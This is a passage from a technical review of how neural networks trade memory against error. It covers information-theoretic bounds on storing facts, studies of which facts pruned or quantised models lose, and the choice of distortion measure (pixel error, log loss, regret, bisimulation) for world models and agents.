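With q at 1/1024, forgetting a tenth of the facts reduces the memory needed from 10 bits to about 8.5. Making q exactly zero would need infinite memory in the limit, unless the learner rejected everything. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce false acceptances if more facts are forgotten, but it can't reduce both errors unless the model was using its memory inefficiently.

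Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small transformers, of about 8,800 to 33,000 parameters, which had to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The scores for false strings had a tail at high confidence that overlapped the scores for true ones. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates they achieved. But when the training gave little weight to the true strings, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at single values. Guo and Li attributed this to the architecture.

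They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognise 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. These runs used 14–22% more information than the minimum, so the theorem describes trained networks quite well on a task that matches its assumptions. It applies less directly to most knowledge, because real facts have patterns and a model can often reject a false claim without having stored anything about it.

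The memory in the theorem is also much smaller than the whole model. Guo and Li argue that random facts compete for space with structured knowledge such as grammar and reasoning, and that structured knowledge takes precedence because it reduces the training loss more. A model with billions of parameters might therefore have little room for a particular family of facts.

### Facts that the model has seen and still gets wrong

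A wrong answer to a factual question can mean that the model never saw the fact, or that it saw the fact and stored it too coarsely. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a lower bound on error that separates these two causes. In their setup, each of N questions has one of K possible answers, drawn at random. The learner sees the answers to M questions, compresses them into at most B bits, and then answers a question drawn from all N.

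The bound follows in four steps:

1. A memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it holds at most B bits of information about the M answers.
2. The learner's replies to those questions come from the memory, so they cannot contain more information about the answers than the memory does.
3. Rate-distortion theory gives the lowest error rate D that is possible at each number of bits per fact. For K equally likely answers, R(D) = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D log₂(K − 1), where h₂ is the binary entropy in bits. Call the inverse of this function δ. The error on the facts the learner saw is then at least δ(B/M).
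4. On questions it never saw, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

Weighting the two kinds of question by their shares gives

error ≥ (M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

The bound favours the learner in one respect, because it charges nothing for remembering which questions it has seen. With ten possible answers, storing one perfectly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits has room for 48. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens when the learner has to spread those 160 bits evenly over more facts, with 5,000 questions in all:

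| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on those facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

The overall error improves while the learner's memory of any particular fact gets much worse. An average score would again hide the loss.

Storing 48 answers perfectly and guessing the rest gives an overall error of 89.1%, which is worse than spreading the memory over 2,000 facts. When the measure is the error rate, the first fraction of a bit about a fact removes more errors than the last. An ideal store would therefore give rare facts fewer bits instead of dropping them at a sharp cut-off. Under log loss, spreading has no such advantage, because each bit stored about a random answer saves one bit of loss whenever the question comes up. The best store therefore fills up strictly in order of frequency.

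Wang and colleagues point out that more training data need not harm a learner with limited memory, because a learner that can store facts selectively may leave out the extra ones. Its knowledge of the earlier facts suffers only if something forces all the facts, earlier and extra, to share the same space.

They tested the idea by teaching language models made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA adapters of different ranks as a rough stand-in for different amounts of memory. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates on facts from the training set were:

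| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%. The models learned small sets of facts well and large sets badly, and a higher rank let them learn larger sets before failing. Three other models showed the same rise in error as the sets grew at rank 16. Rephrasing the questions also exposed weak storage. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on 2,048 facts got 5.2% of direct questions wrong and 19.6% of paraphrased ones.

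Models made fewer errors when questions shared underlying facts. In one comparison, every group of ten questions depended on a single fact. With 8,192 questions, the error was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when all the answers were independent. But the models did not get the full benefit of this structure. With 28,672 questions, which depended on only 2,868 facts, the error was 56.3%, while models given 2,048 independent facts had an error of 8.3%.

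These results fit the bound qualitatively, but the adapters may not have run out of space. Judging by the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a rank-4 adapter on the layers that Wang and colleagues chose has roughly three million trainable weights. Guo and Li measured 0.17 bits per trainable weight for their own rank-4 adapters. At that rate, the Qwen3-8B adapter could hold about 500,000 bits, while 28,672 random digits need only 95,000. The model saw each fact twenty times in training, which may have been too few to fill that space. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can store under a given training procedure, which could be well below the limit set by the number of weights.

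### Early tests on pruned and quantised networks

Both theorems treat every fact as equally common. The prediction that rare facts are lost first comes instead from the budget argument. One way to test it is to shrink a network and see which facts it loses. Engineers routinely shrink networks to make them cheaper to run, using methods such as pruning, which removes weights or whole layers, and quantisation, which stores each of the network's numbers with fewer bits.

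The first results seemed to confirm the prediction. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, using a collection of celebrity faces called CelebA. They pruned the networks gradually during training. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the new errors fell unevenly. The false-positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond, rose by 49.54% of its original value for men and by 6.32% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to protect the overall score.

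Those percentages are relative changes in small numbers. Men's false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. The false positives for men were also errors on men who are not blond, who are common in the data. The false-negative rate measures errors on the rare group, blond men. The unpruned networks already missed 62.65% of blond men, and pruning raised this to about 68%. For blond women, the rate rose from 19.09% to about 27%. Accuracy fell more for blond women in percentage points (7.7 against 5.3), but more for blond men as a share of the initial correct answers (14% against 9.5%), so whether the rare group suffered most depends on the measure. There was also some more general evidence, since rare attributes were over-represented among the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed.

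Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, found that compression sometimes helps minority subgroups. They applied 18 compression methods and settings to BERT, an early language model, trained each version on three classification tasks, and measured its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst. On MultiNLI, however, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compression usually reduced this accuracy. The full model scored 64.1% on its worst subgroup, while the smallest distilled version, trained to imitate a larger model, scored 19.3%. A task on US Supreme Court opinions showed a similar decline, although some of its subgroups had as few as three test cases.

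On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, 11 of the 18 compressed models did better on the worst subgroup than the full model. The full model scored 52.2% and a version trained to tolerate quantisation reached 60.2%, but two versions quantised after training fell to about 36%. Gee and colleagues suggest that the full model overfits this data set, so a smaller model has to learn features that work across subgroups. The budget argument offers another possible reason. The two minority subgroups of CivilComments make up about 5% and 7% of its training data, whereas those of MultiNLI make up 1% or less, so more of the remaining capacity may have gone to the CivilComments subgroups. This is only an inference from two data sets that differ in many other ways.

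### When common facts lose proportionally more

The broadest test on current kinds of language model contradicts the simple prediction. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026; not the group that derived the learnability thresholds) compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it. They used eleven methods at various strengths. Four quantised the weights to 4, 3 or 2 bits, five removed individual weights, and two removed whole layers. They did not train the models further to repair the damage.

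Wu and colleagues' main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They sorted the questions by how many Wikipedia page views their subject had and divided them into three equal groups, from common facts at the top to rare ones at the bottom. They repeated the analysis on Head-to-Tail, a benchmark that covers films, books, academic topics and general knowledge.

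They looked at the results in two ways. Absolute accuracy is the share of questions in a group that the compressed model answers correctly. Relative retention is that accuracy divided by the accuracy of the original model on the same group:

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression

Suppose compression reduces accuracy from 50% to 40% on common facts and from 20% to 18% on rare ones. The compressed model is still much more accurate on common facts, but it has lost 20% of its original accuracy on them, compared with 10% on rare facts.

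In absolute terms, common facts stayed ahead. The original models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on them than on the other two groups, and common facts remained the most accurate group as long as the model still worked at all. Relative retention showed the opposite order. The table counts the results over 105 combinations of model and compression setting, comparing each group's retention with the model's overall retention:

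| Result | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of rare facts is above the overall figure | 104 | 93 |
| Retention of common facts is below the overall figure | 92 | 49 |
| Retention of rare facts is above that of common facts | 104 | 82 |

The size of the difference varied with the method. With three of the four quantisation methods at 4 bits, every group's retention was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall figure. On PopQA, methods that removed a fixed number of weights from every small block left retention of rare facts 22.7 to 39.5 points above the overall figure and retention of common facts 3.6 to 14.4 points below it. When Wu and colleagues removed layers with a method called ShortGPT, the gap between rare and common facts was widest with 10–15% of the layers gone, at 42 to 53 points depending on the model. The gap narrowed when they removed 25%, because the models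 then retained very few facts of any kind.

The count of 104 out of 105 overstates the evidence somewhat. All the settings share the same three models and the same questions, so they are far from independent. In some settings a model had almost entirely broken down, and the ratio of two very low accuracies is a poor measure of memory. On Head-to-Tail, retention of common facts was below the overall figure in fewer than half of the settings. Still, Wu and colleagues tested many settings, and on PopQA they hardly ever found rare facts disappearing first.

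Even under mild compression, the models got wrong 22–35% of the PopQA questions they had originally answered correctly. With 5% of the layers removed, they lost 19.1% of their correct answers about rare facts and 38–40% of those in the other two groups. The models often remained confident in their new errors, so a user could not rely on low confidence to spot them. After calibration, median confidence in these wrong answers was between 0.4 and 0.6 under mild to moderate compression, and usually higher for common facts than for rare ones.

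### Explaining the conflicting results

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, published a month later, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found a strong effect in the expected direction. They quantised the activations of four small language models to 4 bits. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, so quantising them limits what each step can pass on but doesn't change the stored weights. They asked the models 2,000 trivia questions and measured how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question without quantisation.

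Each model lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model got right. Of the answers that all the others got right, three of the models lost only 6–9% and the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19%. The pattern held among answers in which the original model was equally confident. Across all the questions, the odds of losing an answer fell by about half for each additional model that got it right.

The losses did not seem to depend much on the compression method. Different quantisers removed many of the same answers from a given model, and random noise of similar strength also damaged the least widely known facts most. This suggests that the models store such facts less robustly, so almost any disturbance can destroy them. These results give no evidence that the compression itself determined which facts survived.

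Several differences between these studies could explain why they disagree. The explanations below are inferences, because no one has yet tested them against each other.

Guessing may be part of the explanation. A model can sometimes infer the country of an obscure village from its name, without having stored any facts about it. Suppose a model guesses 10% of the answers correctly in every group, and has stored the answers to another 35% of questions about common subjects and 5% of those about rare ones. Its accuracy is then 45% on common subjects and 15% on rare ones. If compression destroys half of the stored answers about common subjects and four-fifths of those about rare ones, accuracy falls to 27.5% and 11%. The model keeps 61% of its original accuracy on common subjects and 73% on rare ones, even though it lost a larger share of its stored answers about rare subjects. Tracking individual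 answers, as Wu and colleagues did, does not remove this distortion, because the answers that were correct before compression include the guesses.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu's measure of rarity largely excludes this kind of guess, since other models could make it too. But the measure has its own bias, because an answer that only one model gets right may be right by luck, and such an answer is unlikely to survive a disturbance. Their check on confidence makes luck less likely to be the whole explanation. Page views and the number of models that answer correctly also select different questions, since every model can be right about an obscure subject and only one can be right about a famous one.

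The timing of the compression may also matter. The budget argument describes a learner that stores whatever best reduces its training loss. When a network is pruned during training, as in the work of Hooker and colleagues, it can move important knowledge into the remaining weights, and it lowers its training loss mostly by keeping what is common. The methods that Wu and colleagues tested compress a finished model without training it further. They use at most a small sample of text to decide which weights to remove or how to round them, and they do not rank facts by frequency times loss avoided per bit. If the argument holds anywhere, it is in the original training, and the 30-point lead of common facts before any compression fits the argument better than any of the losses afterwards.

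Training under a restriction particularly harms the learning of rare facts, although limited memory need not be the cause. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on invented biographies, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times. Some networks did their matrix multiplications in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, and the others used 16 bits. The 4-bit networks needed about 1.3 times as many appearances to learn a fact equally well, or 1.5 times when the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text. Yet the overall loss on test data differed by only 0.5% and 2% in the two settings.

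For the networks trained only on biographies, Lu and Zhang found that the added loss was 0.67 to 0.85 nats for facts that appeared one to four times, and at most 0.07 for facts that appeared 32 times or more. It averaged 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when each fact counted in proportion to its frequency, as it does in an ordinary test of loss. An improved version of the 4-bit method removed 60% of the gap in overall loss but only 42% of the extra appearances needed.

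The 4-bit networks had no less memory than the others, because Lu and Zhang kept the master copy of the weights in 32 bits throughout. Noise in the training signal slowed the learning of every fact by roughly the same factor. Common facts appeared often enough for the network to learn them anyway, but rare ones did not. So a network can be poor at rare facts because it ran out of memory, because it learned too slowly, or because later compression damaged what it had stored. Training on invented biographies could separate these causes, since the experimenter knows how often each fact appeared and no one can guess the answers. An experimenter could train networks of several sizes until they stopped improving, record which facts each had learned, and then prune the networks and see which facts disappeared.

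## Choosing the distortion measure

Error rates on factual questions and extra nats of log loss are two of many distortion measures. A network that controls a robot or plans ahead can go wrong in ways that neither captures well. The analyst's choice of measure can change whether a merge counts as generalisation or over-generalisation.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two equally common kinds of room, which look the same except for a small sign. Every room has a main door and a side door. The main door always leads to a safe corridor. The side door leads to another safe corridor in "corridor rooms", but in "stair rooms" it opens onto a staircase, and the robot falls. The visit ends when the robot leaves safely, which earns it 1, or falls, which earns it 0. In the training data, it tried the side door on only one visit in a thousand.

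If the robot's network gives both kinds of room the same code, it saves one bit (0.69 nats) of rate per visit. The cost depends on the measure:

| Measure | Cost of merging the rooms |
|---|---|
| Squared error per pixel | 0.00025 |
| Extra log loss in predicting the next view | 0.0007 nats per visit |
| Reward lost when the main door works | 0 |
| Reward lost in the worse-affected kind of room when the main door is locked | 0.5 |
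| Bisimulation distance | 1, the largest possible here |

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error compares the input with a copy that a decoder rebuilds from the code. For an image with n pixels, the usual formula is

d(x,x̂) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Suppose the robot's camera has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The sign covers ten of them and is black in corridor rooms and white in stair rooms. After a merge, the decoder's best reconstruction is a grey sign, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on each of the ten pixels, or 0.00025 averaged over the image. Now suppose sunlight makes every pixel brighter by 0.1 on half of the visits. Leaving out the sunlight also saves one bit, but it gives an average error of 0.0025, ten times as much. A code with room for only one of the two facts would keep the sunlight and drop the sign.

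The measure can also exaggerate harmless changes. Inverting or rotating an image produces a huge pixel error, but *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it often destroys no relevant information.

Reconstruction error suits systems whose job is to reproduce their input. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) makes this point about compression and image generation, but warns that the same objective rewards a network for encoding noise. For example, in *Segment to Focus* (2026), world models trained with LAPO, a method that infers actions from video, reproduced distracting background footage and camera shake pixel by pixel. The models stopped reproducing the background when the loss covered only selected pixels.

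Another remedy is to weight the pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives pixels more weight if hiding them changes what a controller does. But hiding the sign would not affect a controller that always uses the main door, so this weighting would drop the sign too.

### Log loss on predictions

The information bottleneck measures the damage to predictions of a target Y:

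d(x,x̂) = KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x̂) )

Let Y be the robot's next camera view, given the door it takes. With a merged code, the model gives the corridor and the staircase a probability of 50% each whenever the robot opens the side door. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the distortion on one visit in a thousand. The best code therefore merges the rooms when the weight on rate is above 0.001. If the robot had used the side door on half of its training visits, this threshold would have been 0.5. The building is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot behaved while collecting data.

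Log loss does not account for the consequences of an error, so it would penalise confusing a corridor with a cupboard exactly as much as confusing it with a staircase. It suits forecasting and is the natural starting point for language models. But Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that a representation good enough for prediction need not be good enough for control. It can predict every future observation correctly and still lose a distinction that affects the reward, if the reward does not appear in the observations.

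The researcher must also choose the target Y, and that choice determines the distortion measure. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) explains how to write the bottleneck as an ordinary rate-distortion problem by treating each code as the forecast r of Y that it produces. The distortion is then KL(p(y|x)‖r), which is fixed before anyone chooses an encoder but still depends on Y.

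### Lost reward and value equivalence

For a system that acts, one can measure the reward it loses by choosing from the code instead of the full input:

d(x,x̂) = maxₐ Q(x,a) − Q(x,π(x̂))

Here Q(x,a) is the expected reward for action a in situation x, and π(x̂) is the action that the system chooses when it sees only the code. This loss is called regret. While the main door works, the robot can use it everywhere, so the merge causes no regret. If the main door is locked and waiting for help is worth 0.5, the best choice is the side door in corridor rooms and waiting in stair rooms. With a merged code the robot has to do the same thing in both, so it loses 0.5 in one kind of room. If waiting were worth 0.9, it could wait everywhere and never lose more than 0.1.

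*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which applies this measure to the memory of language-model agents, gives the exact condition for a safe merge. For a given query, histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if a single action is within ε of the best for each of them. An audit that compares histories only in pairs can miss an unsafe merge. Suppose there are three histories and three actions, and each history has a different action that fails. Any two histories then have a good action in common, but no action is good for all three.

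*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) likewise finds that a code can achieve zero regret by preserving only which situations call for the same policy. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, express the trade-off the other way round, as the highest expected utility an agent can reach with a given number of bits.

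Regret applies to chosen actions. Value equivalence applies the same idea to a world model that an agent uses for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which takes a guess v at the value of each state and updates it by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r + c v(s′) ]

The expectation is over the reward r, the next state s′ and the action that policy π takes in state s. The discount factor c reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

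If Π contains only the policy "leave by the main door", a model that merges the two kinds of room is exactly equivalent to the true one. If Π also contains "leave by the side door", the two models are no longer equivalent, because that policy's true expected reward is 1 in one kind of room and 0 in the other, and the merged model has to predict the same number for both.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a distortion measure by taking the largest squared difference over all the listed policies, functions and states:

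d(M,M̃) = max over π, v and s of ( T_π v(s) − T̃_π v(s) )²

The robot's merged model has a distortion of 0 when the list contains only the main-door policy, and at least 0.25 once the side-door policy is added. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) shows that a distortion of D adds at most H√D to the error in the value of an episode with H steps. For 100 steps and a distortion of 0.0001, the added error is at most 1 out of a possible 100. Arumugam and Van Roy's rate is the information kept about the whole environment, whose rules the agent is still learning, rather than the information kept in a summary of the current situation.

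Value equivalence works well when the model has a known purpose. Grimm and colleagues argue that it helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which uses a learned model to plan in board games and video games. They also prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that isn't value equivalent even when the available class contains one that is, so the model with the lowest log loss may not be the best for planning.

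### Bisimulation

Bisimulation compares states without needing a list of policies. Under the definition in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but one can find the groups by starting with all the states together and splitting any group whose members differ in these rewards or probabilities, until none do.

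Exact bisimulation is very strict, since a tiny difference in one probability separates two states. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance. With rewards at full weight and later differences discounted by c, it is

d(s,s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + c W(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a)) ]

P(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two states at distance zero are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

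The distance between the two kinds of room is 1, because opening the side door earns 1 in one kind and 0 in the other. The formula takes the maximum over actions, so the distance is the same however rarely the robot opens that door. Rare outcomes, however, add little to the distance. If the side door in stair rooms led to a safe corridor 99.9% of the time and to the staircase otherwise, the distance would be only 0.001.

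Many practical versions lack this protection when an action is rare. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses Castro's version, which compares states under one fixed policy. The distance between the rooms is again 0.001 for a robot that takes the side door on one visit in a thousand, and zero for a robot that never takes it.

Bisimulation suits cases in which the reward is fixed but the future policy is not. It ignores anything that never affects the reward, so when every state has the same reward, as in an example from Ferns and colleagues, all the states are bisimilar. A new task with a new reward can require distinctions that the old distance ignored. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) avoids tying the representation to one task by leaving out the reward term and comparing only how states change. But without rewards, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the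 equation, so another part of the training has to prevent the network from merging all the states.

The measure can also be too strict. When a walking robot's left leg is planted, it has to move the right one, and vice versa. Bisimulation treats these states as different because the same command has different effects. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses a version that compares each action with its best match in the other state.

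Estimating the distortion measure introduces errors. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) describes experiments in which representations trained with a bisimulation objective encoded irrelevant, time-correlated noise, apparently because the learned transition model had captured it. Calculating the measure exactly requires the true states and rules, which are available mainly in artificial environments such as games.

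### Human similarity judgements

A measure can also come from people's ratings of how alike two things are. If the ratings give a similarity s between 0 and 1, a common conversion is

d(x,x̂) = −ln s(x,x̂)

A distortion measure can follow the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Collecting people's similarity ratings for every pair of images is impractical, so engineers often use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images' internal features in an image-recognition network. Its designers fitted this distance to human judgements. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) adds LPIPS to the pixel error with equal weight.

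Such measures suit pictures and sounds made for people. For other purposes, human judgements of similarity can be a poor guide. For example, people would rate the robot's two kinds of room as almost identical. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) trained an image compressor to keep only what prediction tasks needed. It used less than a thousandth of the bits needed by JPEG, a format designed for human viewers, without making classification less accurate. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, an automatic measure of descriptive similarity was only weakly related to whether pieces of conversation could serve as compatible evidence (a rank correlation of 0.10). That measure was not a human rating, but the result shows that similarity can be a weak predictor of how information can be used.

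### Every system is optimal under some measure

With so many distortion measures available, we can usually find one that makes a given system look good. *To Code, or Not to Code* (Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli, 2003) proves a precise version of this for communication systems. An encoder turns each symbol from a source into an input for a noisy channel, and a decoder turns the channel's output into a reconstruction. Each channel input has a cost, such as the power needed to transmit it. The system is optimal if no other system, however complex, achieves less distortion at the same cost or the same distortion at a lower cost.

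Engineers normally fix the cost and the distortion and then look for a good code. Gastpar and colleagues reversed the order. They took an arbitrary source, encoder, channel and decoder, and asked which costs and distortions would make the combination optimal. Such functions exist as long as the decoder loses no information, so that the reconstruction says as much about the source as the channel's output says about its input. The cost of an input z in use has to be

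cost(z) = a KL( p(y|z) ‖ p(y) ) + constant

where y is the channel's output and a is a positive number. An input whose outputs are more distinctive has to cost more. The formulas themselves were older, as Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge, but they combined them into a general test of optimality.

For a neural network the rate takes the place of the channel, and only the distortion measure remains to be chosen. Its form follows from the general equation for optimal encoders that Tishby and colleagues recall, written here with the compression price γ:

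p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) exp(−d(x,x̂)/γ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d(x,x̂) = −γ ln [ p(x̂|x) / p(x̂) ] − γ ln Z(x)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(x|x̂)/p(x). Collecting all the terms that depend only on x into a function d₀(x) leaves the matching measure:

**d(x,x̂) = −γ ln p(x|x̂) + d₀(x)**

An error costs more if the code made the true input seem less likely. To check that the network really is optimal under this measure, let q be any rival encoder that uses the same codes. Its average distortion plus γ times its rate comes to

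γ H(X) + E[d₀(X)] + γ E[ KL( q(x|x̂) ‖ p(x|x̂) ) ]

The first two terms do not depend on the rival. The last term is never negative and is zero for the original network, so no rival does better.

Gastpar and colleagues illustrate the result with fair coin flips sent over a channel that reverses some of them. Suppose it reverses 10%. Then −ln p(x|x̂) is 0.105 when the received bit is correct and 2.303 when it is wrong. Subtracting 0.105 and dividing by 2.197 turns these values into 0 and 1, which count errors. Sending the bits uncoded is therefore optimal when distortion is the error rate. For a biased coin, *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) derives an optimal code with the same structure, in which the original differs from the reconstruction with probability D, whichever value the reconstruction takes.

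The matching measure in the coin example is one that people already use, but in general it need not be. If a robot network separates every situation except the two kinds of room, its matching measure assigns zero distortion to confusing the rooms and infinite distortion to every other confusion. Another network might separate the rooms but merge the lift with the lift shaft, and it would be optimal under a measure that assigns zero distortion to that mistake. For any network that always gives the same input the same code, the matching measure restates the network's grouping as a table of distortion values.

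Saying that a network lies near the optimal curve is therefore meaningful only if the distortion measure has been chosen on other grounds. A cost matrix inferred from a system's own errors will tend to make that system look efficient. *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* (Xu, Huang and You, 2026) adds that one operating point provides a candidate measure only at that point. To explain a whole curve, a single measure has to fit at every level of compression, with only the multiplier and the term d₀(x) allowed to change. A network compressed to several levels could fail that test, but passing it would show only that the network was consistent about which errors it avoided, and those might not be the errors that matter to its users.

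A fixed measure can be uninformative too. If the target is the input itself, the distortion is the remaining uncertainty H(X|X̂). The rate is H(X) − H(X|X̂), so rate and distortion always add up to H(X). Xu and colleagues show that the optimal curve is this same straight line, so every encoder lies on it, whichever inputs it merges.

### Fixing the measure in advance

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to choose the measure before looking at the network. This works well when the system has one job and the measure describes it. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) sets out the theory for cases where the measure doesn't describe the job. The encoder picks codes to suit one measure, but the user judges the results by another, and the lowest distortion the user can get at each rate forms a separate curve. A network can therefore be optimal by the stated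 measure and poor by the user's, like the code that kept the sunlight and dropped the sign.

A general-purpose model has no single job. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the goal of a generalist agent as high reward averaged over environments and tasks. This is a proper measure, but someone has to decide how much weight each environment and task gets. If the main door is locked on a fraction f of visits, the robot loses 0.25f on average by merging the rooms, and f may be unknown in advance.

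Dubois and colleagues specify a set of transformations, such as the crops and colour changes commonly used to train image classifiers. They then calculate the rate needed for every task whose answers those transformations leave unchanged, without having to list each one. This excludes any task in which a transformation changes the answer. If the set includes blanking out small patches, for example, the compressor may discard the robot's sign.

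### Using several measures

An analyst can instead score the network under several measures and report where the results differ. Xu and colleagues show how to extend the theory by setting a separate distortion limit for each measure, which replaces the curve with a surface of optimal rates. Differences between the results can show how a model fails. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), which compares robot rollouts generated by world models with reference executions, some models predicted success rates quite well but misrepresented which failures occurred, or when. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) separates two faults that could look the same under a single score: a model can be too optimistic about failing actions, or it can fail to distinguish them from successful ones even when it gives both a low value.

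The reader still has to decide which measure resembles the intended use. One could avoid that decision by requiring low distortion under all of them. *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures* (2008) describes earlier work on minimising the largest expected distortion over a class of measures. But a broad enough class rules out almost every merge. Grimm and colleagues prove the corresponding result for value equivalence, where the set of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model of the environment is left. With finitely many states and actions, one suitable policy per action and one suitable function per state are enough.

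*General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. A representation that must perform well in every possible use therefore cannot be compressed much, but distortion measures that cover only some uses may omit the one that matters.

### Average or worst context

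The weighting of contexts is a separate choice from the measure itself. If context k has share p_k and distortion D_k, the two usual summaries are

D_average = Σ p_k D_k

D_worst = max over k of D_k

The average distortion only loosely limits the distortion D_k in a context that makes up a small share ε of the data. Since ε D_k cannot exceed the average, D_k can be as large as D_average/ε. For the Sunday shops at ε = 1%, the average of 0.0172 nats allows up to 1.72 nats in resorts, close to the actual 1.69. For a context that makes up a millionth of the data, the same average would allow 17,200 nats, and for an absent context it sets no limit.

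Rosas's work shows why people use averages anyway. His guarantee on the value of an agent's decisions depends on the state where the abstraction performs worst. Calculating that worst case often takes a lot of computation, so his compression method minimises the bisimulation distance averaged over a chosen distribution of states and actions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* keeps the worst case, which is also hard to compute. Deciding whether a given number of memory states can keep the worst loss below a limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

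Judging by the worst context prevents the average from hiding the loss in a rare context, but it can increase the loss in common ones. Suppose the code for towns still merges resorts with ordinary towns. To minimise the worst extra loss, the model should give Sunday opening a probability of 50% everywhere, which adds 0.37 nats in both kinds of town. The average extra loss is then about 21 times what it was, because ordinary towns previously had almost none. Encoding the two kinds of town separately removes the problem, if the network has enough rate to do so.

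The worst score can also be low by chance. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 100 contexts, and each context has ten test questions, there is a 72% chance that at least one context will have a measured accuracy of 60% or less. An analyst would need to retest the worst contexts with new questions before concluding that the model had merged them.

Changing the weighting cannot fix an unsuitable measure. Under pixel error, merging the robot's rooms produces a distortion of 0.00025 in both kinds of room, so the worst case is as small as the average. A worst-case test also requires someone to divide the data into contexts. If an analyst counted all the rooms in the building as one context, the score for that context would itself be an average, and the test would miss the staircase.

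## Measuring the rate of a trained network

The analyst chooses the distortion measure, but the rate is always the mutual information I(X;X̂). For most trained networks, this is either infinite or a constant that training doesn't change, so the analyst has to measure a slightly different quantity.

### Why the exact rate is uninformative

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a unit receives a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and outputs tanh(x), a strictly increasing function. Divide the range of x into k equal intervals. The output determines which interval x came from, so it holds at least ln k nats of information about x. Since k can be arbitrarily large, this information is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses the same idea to prove that the rate is infinite for deep networks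 in general.

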